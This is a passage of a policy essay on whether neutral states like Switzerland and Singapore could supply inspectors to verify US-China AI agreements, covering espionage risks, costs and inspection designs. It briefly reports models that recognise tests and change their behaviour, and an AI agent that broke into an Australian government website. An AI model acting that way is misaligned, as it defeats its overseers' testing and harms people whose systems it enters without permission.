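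The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020. Many customers had bought from Crypto AG partly because it was Swiss. China and the Soviet Union suspected its ties to the West and never became customers.

Most employees did not know who owned the company. One salesman, Hans Bühler, travelled to Iran in 1992 and spent nine months in prison there on suspicion of spying. He told his interrogators the truth as he knew it. The company paid $1 million for his release, then dismissed him and tried to recover the money.

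In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. Swiss intelligence later benefited from this knowledge but did not inform the Federal Council until late 2019. The committee considered the cooperation with the Americans legal, but it criticised the failure to inform the government and concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions.

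The affair weakens any argument that governments should trust a device because it is Swiss. If a Swiss company made the secure processors that check an AI chip's work, a Swiss minister could sincerely assure Beijing that the processors were safe and be wrong, because his intelligence service had not told him what it knew. The American and Chinese governments would both need to examine the design, take random units apart and perhaps build their own copies.

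The same caution applies to staff, because an inspector's honesty would not protect China if someone had tampered with her laptop before she left Bern. China has more reason to worry about this than the United States, since the CIA co-owned Crypto AG. The parliamentary inquiry counts somewhat in Switzerland's favour because it exposed embarrassing facts about Swiss officials, but it came 27 years after Swiss intelligence had learned the truth about the company.

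### Engineers, chips and tests

Switzerland has a strong research base for its size. ETH Zurich has more than 25,000 students, and its sister institute in Lausanne, EPFL, has about 14,000. They share Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. Alps is slightly larger than the imaginary data centre in the earlier example of a limit on training runs. On the same assumptions, it could reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations in 27 days.

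Swiss researchers have also trained a large language model, Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the main run needed roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two-thirds of the limit in the example.

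The Apertus team published the model's weights, code and training methods, and documented the training data so that others could reconstruct it. This makes Apertus good practice material for inspectors. An instructor could falsify some of the training run's records and see whether the inspectors noticed. But the leading American and Chinese companies use far more chips and keep many of their methods secret, so practice on Apertus would not fully prepare inspectors to work there.

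The Alps supercomputer could perhaps serve as the trusted data centre where inspectors rerun a sample of a company's jobs, but its chips are American, and China might fear hidden access. Participants in a Swiss consultation also pointed out that the country lacks production-ready AI computing certified for private or regulated work. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) summarises the consultation, which included a roundtable and 55 written submissions.

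Switzerland's most important gap is in testing. It appears to have no AI safety institute or other public body that regularly tests frontier models, the most advanced ones, for dangerous abilities. The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity in Zug does related but much narrower work, looking for security flaws in digital products. Switzerland could hire from companies with AI offices in Zurich, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but China would then want to know whether inspectors had recently worked for a company they were to inspect, or hoped to work for one later.

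### How a laboratory earns a designation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to laboratories in its member states, which it chooses mainly for their skill rather than their nationality. A laboratory must first be accredited for its quality controls, then pass difficult tests. The organisers add chemicals to samples of soil, water or other material, and the laboratory normally has fifteen days to identify them. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test. To be designated, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in three consecutive tests, and it must keep taking the tests to stay designated.

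When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine it. The OPCW adds control samples and removes information about where each sample came from. The United States and China both have designated laboratories, so a state does not need to be neutral to take part.

Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute near Bern, has held a designation since 1998, but its reputation is older. In 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, the UN had samples from Iran analysed at Spiez and at a laboratory in Sweden. Both found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. The result was harder to dismiss because two laboratories in different countries agreed.

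In 2018 Spiez became part of the dispute over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, claimed to have seen confidential findings from Spiez that pointed to BZ, a different chemical from the nerve agent Britain had named. The OPCW explained that a precursor of BZ came from a control sample it had added to check the laboratories' work. Spiez could not publish its report to settle the matter because the results belonged to the OPCW.

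That April, Dutch authorities had also caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's computer network. The officers had train tickets to Switzerland, and Dutch officials said the Spiez laboratory was their next target. Even a laboratory that works only with samples may need protection from a major intelligence service.

An AI inspectorate could copy parts of this system. It might give candidate teams from several countries the same registry of 1,000 computing jobs, 20 of them false, and designate the teams that found nearly all the false entries without accusing an honest operator. Two teams from different countries would then examine each real case. A Swiss team would have to qualify through its test results. This fits the view of some participants in the consultation that Switzerland's reliable institutions are a better asset than its neutrality.

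Other parts would be harder to copy. An inspector can divide a soil sample and send it to two countries, but a company will not want copies of its best model to leave the building. The OPCW can hide where a sample came from, but testers might be able to identify an AI model's developer from its answers. Methods for testing AI models are also much less settled than those for identifying nerve agents.

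### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups will attend, and the organisers plan preparatory events.

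The summit gives American and Chinese officials a place to meet, but it has no mandate to inspect anything or appoint inspectors. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on the preparations, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026) that a small country could not impose solutions and would concentrate on subjects where broad agreement seemed possible. The GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace consultation recommended practical tools, such as audit templates, instead of a universal treaty. A shared audit template could help inspectors later if Washington and Beijing agreed on what companies had to record.

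## Singapore as a source of AI inspectors

Singapore has a national AI safety institute, which Switzerland lacks, and it has twice brought American and Chinese AI researchers together to agree on a research agenda. But it is not legally a neutral state, and American forces use its bases.

### Non-aligned, with American forces at its bases

Singapore joined the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the Cold War alliances, in 1970. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has described his country as pro-Singapore rather than pro-American or pro-Chinese. No treaty obliges Singapore to stay out of other states' wars, so a future Singaporean government could change this policy. In 2022 Singapore imposed sanctions on Russia without waiting for the UN Security Council.

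A 1990 memorandum lets American forces use Singapore's air and naval bases, and in 2019 the two governments extended it to 2035. Singapore has also ordered 20 American F-35 fighters. If the United States and China went to war, Singapore could let American forces keep using its bases, which a legally neutral state could not do, and China cannot be sure that Singapore would refuse.

Singapore has strong economic reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. China has been its largest partner in goods trade since 2013, and Singapore is one of the largest foreign investors in China. China has also shown that it can apply pressure. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from a training exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months.

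The United States and China might both accept inspectors from Singapore, even though neither is likely to regard it as neutral in the way Switzerland is, just as Egypt accepted American monitors in the Sinai.

### Researchers agree on what to study

On 26 April 2025, Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss research on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It argues that rivals can gain by sharing some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The contributors spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything.

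A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes among its priorities two kinds of tool that inspectors could use: secure testing systems, and hardware that could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

The Chinese contributors in 2026 included staff from Huawei, Alibaba and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The contributor list includes the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes but no American government body. The document describes itself as "not a policy document". An Alibaba researcher can support more funding for secure testing without agreeing to let a Singaporean test Alibaba's next model, and Alibaba could hardly agree to that without the Chinese government's permission.

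In September 2026, Wong and 21 other leaders also signed a statement calling for mandatory tests of advanced models before release. They asked UN members to consider an international institution that would set standards and make verification possible, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The United States and China did not sign, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* noted.

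At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Wong suggested starting with a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Tan Kiat How, a minister for digital development, had called in September for enough common ground on evaluation and incident reporting to keep competition from becoming reckless, speaking at a forum on Singapore's ties with China (The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Washington and Beijing could accept a reporting scheme more easily than inspection, because each would still control what it reported.

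### What the safety institute has tested

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute's *About Us* doesn't give a staff number or a separate budget. The centre has a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million) that began in October 2022, which also pays for research on subjects such as data sharing. Its goals include training 100 researchers. According to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026), the government has set aside a further S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. Little of that money is likely to go towards training inspectors.

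The institute has worked with Japan's institute to translate safety tests into other languages, and with Canada's to examine whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. It has also worked with Korea's to test whether AI agents leak private data during routine tasks. It has used its open-source testing tool, Moonshot, in joint exercises.

These exercises gave Singapore practice in agreeing with foreign colleagues on a test, which any joint inspection would require. They examined how models behave, but an inspector would also have to find out whether a company had hidden chips or falsified its records of training runs. The institute does not list any work of that kind.

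Even tests of behaviour are becoming harder to trust, and a larger institute would have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that some recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw so many signs of this in one of Anthropic's Claude models that it did not consider its results reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

In October 2026, IMDA launched a kit for testing AI agents, with contributions from the institute and more than 20 companies. The kit helps testers check which tools and data an agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The government also introduced an accreditation programme for private AI testing firms (Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*).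 Accredited firms could supply inspectors if they also had to pass difficult practical tests like those for the OPCW's designated laboratories.

Singapore has less experience than Switzerland in training large models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first models in its SEA-LION family from scratch. The larger one had 7 billion weights and learned from about a trillion tokens. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the number used to train the Swiss model Apertus. Later versions are adaptations of models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Singaporean engineers have therefore worked with both American and Chinese models, but only with ones whose weights the companies had already published.

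### Access on the companies' terms

Singapore does not appear to have tested any frontier model before its release, although the United States and Britain have arrangements to do so. In October 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on testing but gives no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Organisations in Singapore can apply to use Anthropic's newest released models for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI has a similar programme. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported an agreement between Singapore and Microsoft in June 2026.

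Under arrangements like these, the company decides what Singapore sees and when. An inspector would need a right to test a model even when the developer prefers to wait. All three agreements are with American companies, and if Singapore could examine only American models, it could not apply the same standard to both sides.

Singapore has limited power to demand more from AI companies. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, then said his country and others had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert the authorities once it was confident an incident had happened, but did not commit to a deadline.

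### Servers that went on to Malaysia

If inspectors tried to trace chips from the factory to the data centre, some of the sales records they needed would be in Singapore. Customers there accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year it reported in February 2025. The government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to Singapore for use in data centres there (The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*). These figures are compatible because a company can buy chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere. The 18% is weak evidence of smuggling, but Singapore would still be inspected as well as supplying inspectors.

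Prosecutors in Singapore allege that Aperia International obtained servers by misleading the manufacturers. According to the charges, its associates told Dell that Aperia would be the final user. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two other companies then bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025 for more than US$100 million. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Shanmugam said in 2025 that servers in the case had gone on to Malaysia and that it was unclear whether they had stayed there. Many people suspect that the servers were meant for China.

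By 13 November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported 41 charges against the latest defendant, for allegedly consenting to money laundering by two companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported that the authorities had also seized assets worth S$56 million. The latest defendant's next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

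The reported charges are for fraud and money laundering under Singaporean law, not for breaches of American export controls. The prosecutions are good evidence that Singapore will act against companies that misuse it as a trading centre. They would not fully reassure Washington, because a company that told its suppliers the truth might break American rules without committing either offence.

American officials have also been looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies sending any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

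### Washington's new licences

On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Having described Singapore this way, Washington would find it awkward to trust the country to count Chinese chips.

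Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong responded the day before the rule took effect, saying that Singapore did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around foreign laws. He also said that officials were talking to Washington about access to chips (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*, 2026).

When American officials review a licence application, they will consider how effective the importing country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with them on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. This gives them influence over any Singaporean inspectors. If a team from Singapore were about to report that an American company had exceeded a limit on training while a Singaporean university was waiting for a licence to import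 2,000 chips, Singapore's government could see the risk to the licence without any threat from Washington.

### Chinese founders and a stake in Anthropic

More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026. Almost half were American, and a smaller group was Chinese, including the research laboratory MiroMind and the video company PixVerse, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). The government wants companies from both countries. Tan compared this aim to Singapore's success as a financial centre, where firms from many countries can do business with confidence.

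The new American rule may make Singapore more attractive to Chinese founders. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a founder who moved the headquarters to Singapore might avoid this part of the rule. Gan's warning would apply to a company that moved only on paper, but officials would have to find out where its managers worked.

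Singapore is also an investor in one of the companies its engineers might inspect. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. If a Singaporean team cleared Anthropic, Beijing could object that the team's government profits from Anthropic's success. Barring Singaporeans from inspecting Anthropic would solve only part of the problem, because a finding against a Chinese competitor could also raise the value of GIC's stake.

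### Finding and protecting the inspectors

Singapore has about six million people, but fewer than four million are citizens. If the United States and China choose inspectors by nationality, many of the engineers who work in Singapore would not count as Singaporean.

If an inspection body kept eight engineers at each of ten companies, five in the United States and five in China, and needed as many again to relieve them, it would need 160 engineers. The Digital Trust Centre set out to train only 100 researchers for all its work. Sweden and Switzerland sent 171 people to Korea in 1953, but Singapore would have to compete with companies such as Google for its engineers. It could more realistically contribute 15 or 20 engineers to a larger body, much as it joined the EU and four of its neighbours to monitor the peace agreement in Aceh.

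Many educated Singaporeans speak both English and Mandarin, so those engineers could read internal messages and interview staff in either country without an interpreter, which few Swiss or Swedish inspectors could do. They also wouldn't need local interpreters, whose own government could punish them after the inspectors left.

Some American politicians might distrust Singaporean inspectors. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Senator Tom Cotton repeatedly asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about links to the Chinese Communist Party, and Chew replied that he was Singaporean. Chew's nationality was no reason to suspect him, but foreign intelligence services do recruit Singaporeans, one of whom pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence. The American government would probably want to check every Singaporean inspector's background itself. China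 would have reason to ask for the same, because Singapore's armed forces work closely with America's.

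## Other states, mixed panels and the design of an inspection body

Britain, Japan and South Korea have AI safety institutes, as Singapore does, but all three are American allies. Brazil and Malaysia have joined a new AI organisation led by China, but it is unclear whether either could supply engineers able to inspect a leading company.

### Eight other candidates

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have published a list of the nationalities it would admit, so a comparison has to rely on indirect signs. Each government now leads its own group of partner countries on AI. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI companies need. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners declared that protecting these supplies was a shared task, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI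 supply chains* (2026). Norway did not sign, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had listed it as a member in June.

The Chinese-led group is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Supercar Blondie, an entertainment website, printed a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The site is an unlikely source, but its numbers of African and Asian members match those in The Straits Times.

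In the table, a candidate's membership in a country's group is a sign that the country might accept the candidate's inspectors. The last column gives evidence, some of it from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), that the candidate can build or test advanced models.

| Country | Signed the American-led declaration | Founding member of the Chinese-led organisation | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
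| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Safety institute; arrangements to test models before release |
| Japan | Yes | No | Safety institute; national project to build models for robots, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips planned |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Safety institute; eight notable models in 2025 |
| India | Yes | No | Unknown |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Norway | No, but in Pax Silica | No | Unknown |
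| Brazil | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Sources | Business Standard; The National | Supercar Blondie | Brookings for Japan's project and South Korea's models |

None of the eight passes both political tests. Singapore would not either, because it signed the American-led declaration and did not join the Chinese-led organisation. Switzerland neither signed the declaration nor joined the organisation. A state marked "unknown" may still have the skills. India, for example, has a huge software industry, but that does not show that its government could assemble a team to check a training run.

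Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, which alarmed American officials. They drafted a letter warning partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives, according to The Indian Express's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. It was unclear whether they would send it. A country that tried to earn both sides' trust by joining both groups might therefore have to leave one.

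These tests are crude, because a government may want a country's minerals without wanting its engineers to read secret code. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The order would have shut out a British inspector as well as a Chinese one, so an agreement would need an explicit exemption for inspectors.

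China would have to change its rules too. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to work inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Membership of the Shanghai organisation also does not make a country China's ally. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets Brazil's decision to join as a hedge, since Brazil is also preparing an AI law modelled on the European Union's.

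### Paying for 200 inspectors

An agreement that required two inspectors on duty at all hours at each of 20 sites would create 40 posts. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post would take four people working 42 hours each. Allowing for holidays, illness and training, the body would need about five people per post, or 200 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100 to enforce the ban on chemical weapons.

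Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The 200 inspectors would cost $20 million a year at $100,000 each, or $100 million at $500,000 each. The higher figure is close to the OSCE's 2017 budget for its whole mission in Ukraine.

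The two governments could afford either sum. According to Brookings, five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, 7,000 times the higher figure, with much of it going to AI infrastructure. Recruiting engineers would be harder. Even at $500,000, an engineer might have to take a pay cut to spend nights in a data centre monitoring work more interesting than their own.

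The body would need such engineers for only half of its 200 posts if the other inspector on each shift watched the gates, cameras and seals. With engineers paid $500,000 and the other inspectors $100,000, pay would total $60 million. The body could also replace one of the two inspectors with cameras for 16 hours a day, which would cut the staff from 200 to about 133.

International bodies already rely heavily on such equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these bodies use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

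### Loyalty, later jobs and spies

Governments could second staff to the inspection body, lending them for a few years while keeping their jobs open at home. This would make the work easier for engineers to accept, but their governments would still decide on their next promotions. If an engineer from Britain's safety institute cleared an American company, China could suspect that she did so to protect her career. Engineers on loan from AI companies would have more recent skills but an even more obvious conflict of interest. The body could reduce these conflicts by paying its inspectors itself and forbidding their home employers to instruct them or recall them early.

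Longer contracts would make inspectors less dependent on former employers, but their skills would become outdated. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They also report that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. A five-year contract with regular technical training might be a reasonable compromise.

Inspectors would also need cooling-off periods. For instance, a new inspector might have to wait two years before inspecting a former employer, and a departing one might have to wait a year before joining a company the body inspects. If the 200 inspectors had five-year contracts, about 40 would leave each year, and paying each of them $500,000 to wait out the year would cost another $20 million annually. After a year, some of what they knew about training methods would be out of date, but their knowledge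 of a company's security weaknesses might still be useful.

Intelligence services would certainly try to recruit inspectors. Suppose each of the 200 inspectors has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of agreeing to spy in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees in the first year is 87%. The body should therefore assume that it has a spy and limit what any one person can learn.

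The inspection body could pair inspectors from different countries and make them leave phones and laptops outside. Inspectors could learn their next posting only a day or two ahead, as the American officers at the gates in the Sinai did. One inspector could see the list of computing jobs, while another could read the code of only the few jobs the team selected for checking.

Background checks would help, but an American agency that examined a Malaysian inspector's debts and family would then have a file that could help it recruit him. A legal duty of secrecy would not remove the risk of leaks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the IAEA's duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets. Such a duty gives a company grounds to complain about a leak, but by then a competitor may have the secret.

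### Four designs

Washington and Beijing could use people from other states in at least four ways. An inspection body could consist only of neutral inspectors. It could be a nominated panel with a neutral chair. American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's sites with neutral witnesses. Or neutrals could look after instruments and data systems that engineers from both countries had built and checked.

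No government has proposed the exact rules in this table, but several of them borrow from earlier missions.

| Rule | Neutral inspectors only | Nominated panel | Rivals with neutral witnesses | Neutral custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves staff | Both governments approve a list each year | Each side chooses two states; both agree on the chair | The host approves the other side's inspectors; both approve the witnesses | Both governments approve the custodians |
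| Who votes | Nobody; the director decides | Five members, by majority | Nobody; each government judges for itself | Nobody; agreed rules trigger an alert |
| Who sees raw data | The body's own staff | The teams of all five member states | The inspecting government, the host and the witnesses | Only the owner; computers check encrypted copies |
| What the body publishes | The finding, 30 days after telling both governments | The finding and any dissents | The witnesses' record of what they saw and where the host refused access | Yearly totals; alerts go only to the two governments |
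| If a state loses acceptance | A reserve state replaces it | Its side chooses another state; a deputy from a different country replaces the chair | Another state sends witnesses; inspections continue meanwhile | A second custodian with a full copy takes over |

Neutral custody depends on technology that would let computers check secret data without showing it to the other side. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a data centre run by a neutral party, with equipment that both rivals have examined. While a company trains a model in its own data centre, machines there produce short digital fingerprints of the work, which both governments receive but cannot use to reconstruct the data.

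The company later sends an encrypted copy of the data to the neutral centre. Computers there check that the copy matches the fingerprints, so the company cannot substitute the records of a harmless job. The computers then run the other government's tests without revealing them to the company. Both governments learn the result, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

Neither government would want the other to test the equipment alone, so the Oxford report proposes a facility where both test it together. Repairs would also be a problem, because an inspector might have to watch whenever a company replaced a broken chip inside sealed equipment.

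Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, a firm that makes verification hardware, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot copies network traffic and repeats some of the computing to check the results. At another company, Lucid Computing, a government-funded team is trying to defeat verification equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. This work is useful, but a one-rack pilot is far from a system that either government could trust with its best model.

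### One undeclared shipment

Suppose both countries must declare AI chips within 30 days of delivery. American intelligence learns that 6,000 chips have reached an undeclared warehouse near Shenzhen. Forty days later, China still has not declared the chips and says the crates contain ordinary graphics cards for video games. In fact, 4,000 AI chips are still there and someone has moved the other 2,000. At the performance assumed in the earlier training-limit example, those 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months.

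In a hypothetical inspection, a neutral body can send a team quickly because China has approved its members in advance. The team counts 4,000 chips and asks for the delivery papers. The owner says he returned the other 2,000 to the supplier because they were faulty, but he has no receipts. The body's director finds that China broke the declaration rule and that 2,000 chips are missing. American officials never see the team's photographs or the chips' serial numbers, so they have to trust the team's account.

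If each side nominated two members of the panel, the United States might choose Britain and Japan, and China might choose Brazil and Malaysia, with a Swiss chair. All five members could probably agree on the number of chips in the crates. If Britain and Japan suspected a hidden data centre while Brazil and Malaysia believed the owner's denial, the chair would have to decide, as India did in Vietnam. Beijing would find an adverse report much harder to dismiss if Brazil voted for it. But five governments would have the inspection photographs, and Britain or Japan might pass them to Washington.

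If Americans inspected the chips themselves, they could compare the serial numbers with intelligence they would not show a neutral team. A neutral witness would record when they arrived, what they counted and which doors the Chinese escorts would not open. Unlike the inspectors at Uiju airfield, she would not need anyone else's signature. If Washington later claimed to have found all 6,000 chips when its inspectors had counted only 4,000, her record would show the difference. China might still refuse to let American officials look around a warehouse, or demand to inspect one in Texas in return.

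Instruments might have detected the problem without American intelligence. Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties jointly monitor the gates of data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors monitored some missile factories, and think this could be ready in less than two years. If a neutral custodian also held the chip makers' delivery records, a computer check on day 31 could show that 6,000 chips had left a factory but never reached a declared site.

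The alert would go to both governments without anyone having to accuse China. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers partly because states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. But an alert would not show what is inside a crate, and chips stored in a warehouse send no data to the monitoring equipment. A shipment from an unmonitored factory would not trigger an alert.

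Whatever the design, someone would have to look for the missing 2,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment and looking for suspicious buildings in infrared satellite images. Inspectors could also visit known data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms. They might still miss a well-hidden site, such as one under water.

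For this dispute, it would probably be best for a neutral party to keep the chip records and for American inspectors then to visit with a neutral witness. The United States would not have to rely on someone else's count, and China would have a record it could use to answer a false accusation. Neutral inspectors would be more attractive if the job were reading a company's code rather than opening crates.

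### When a member state is no longer acceptable

Suppose Switzerland joins European sanctions on China, and China demands that Swiss inspectors leave. The agreement should already name reserve states with trained and approved staff to replace them. The Swiss inspectors could have 60 days to hand over their work but finish any case already under investigation, so that China could not escape an unwelcome finding by demanding that they leave. If China refuses them entry anyway, the body should report each day of denied access to both governments, and the agreement should let the United States suspend access in return for any Chinese inspectors it has admitted.

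Capping each state at 40 of the 200 inspectors would leave at least 160, or four per post, if one state left. They could cover every shift for a while with little time off. The cap should count the EU as one state, because a single EU decision led to the departure of three of the five countries in the Sri Lanka mission. A separate rule should prevent the United States or China from emptying the body through repeated objections, perhaps by letting each object to only one state every two years.

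A nominated panel also needs protection from the governments that choose its members. China should be free to replace Brazil between cases, but not after Brazil has voted against it. The chair should have a deputy from another country, whom both sides approve at the start. Otherwise, if the chair left, either side could stop the panel's work by refusing to agree on a successor.

### Why not inspect each other directly?

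The strongest objection to using third-country inspectors is that the United States and China could inspect each other, as pairs of states usually have in arms control. Each government is more likely to believe its own inspectors than those of a third country. Each can also retaliate at once if the other denies access, by closing its own data centres to the other's inspectors. A neutral state such as Norway could not retaliate this way because China would not be inspecting Norwegian data centres.

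The rivals also have far more of the necessary engineers. South Korea's government counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. American and Chinese engineers would therefore be more likely than engineers from most neutral states to recognise a disguised training run.

Direct inspection might also start sooner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its standard inspection agreement. According to the same paper, an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies and leave China out, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about limits on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. The United States could spend years creating such an agency and still be unable to inspect Chinese companies.

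Chennery and colleagues likewise recommend focusing on bilateral oversight of AI laboratories in the near term while preparing an international inspectorate for later. In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja argue that direct inspection would not depend on goodwill, because reckless AI development in either country could harm both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty includes a joint technical body but still lets the United States and China each run a separate verification effort based on their intelligence services. A neutral inspector would not stop the rivals from spying and would be one more person who could leak what she saw.

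These arguments are strong for inspections that only count chips but weaker for whole-lab inspections, which would expose a company's code and messages. Fear of espionage might keep China out of an international agency, and that fear would be even greater if Chinese officials worked inside OpenAI. Companies would also resist. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. Those inspectors would have worked for an international body, so neutrality may not be enough to reassure AI companies either.

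Direct inspection also leaves each government judging its rival. If Washington said the 2,000 missing chips were in a secret data centre and Beijing denied it, other governments would have no independent account of the inspection. One neutral witness on each shift could provide that account. Covering 20 sites would then take 100 neutrals instead of 200, and few of them would need the skills of an engineer paid $500,000.
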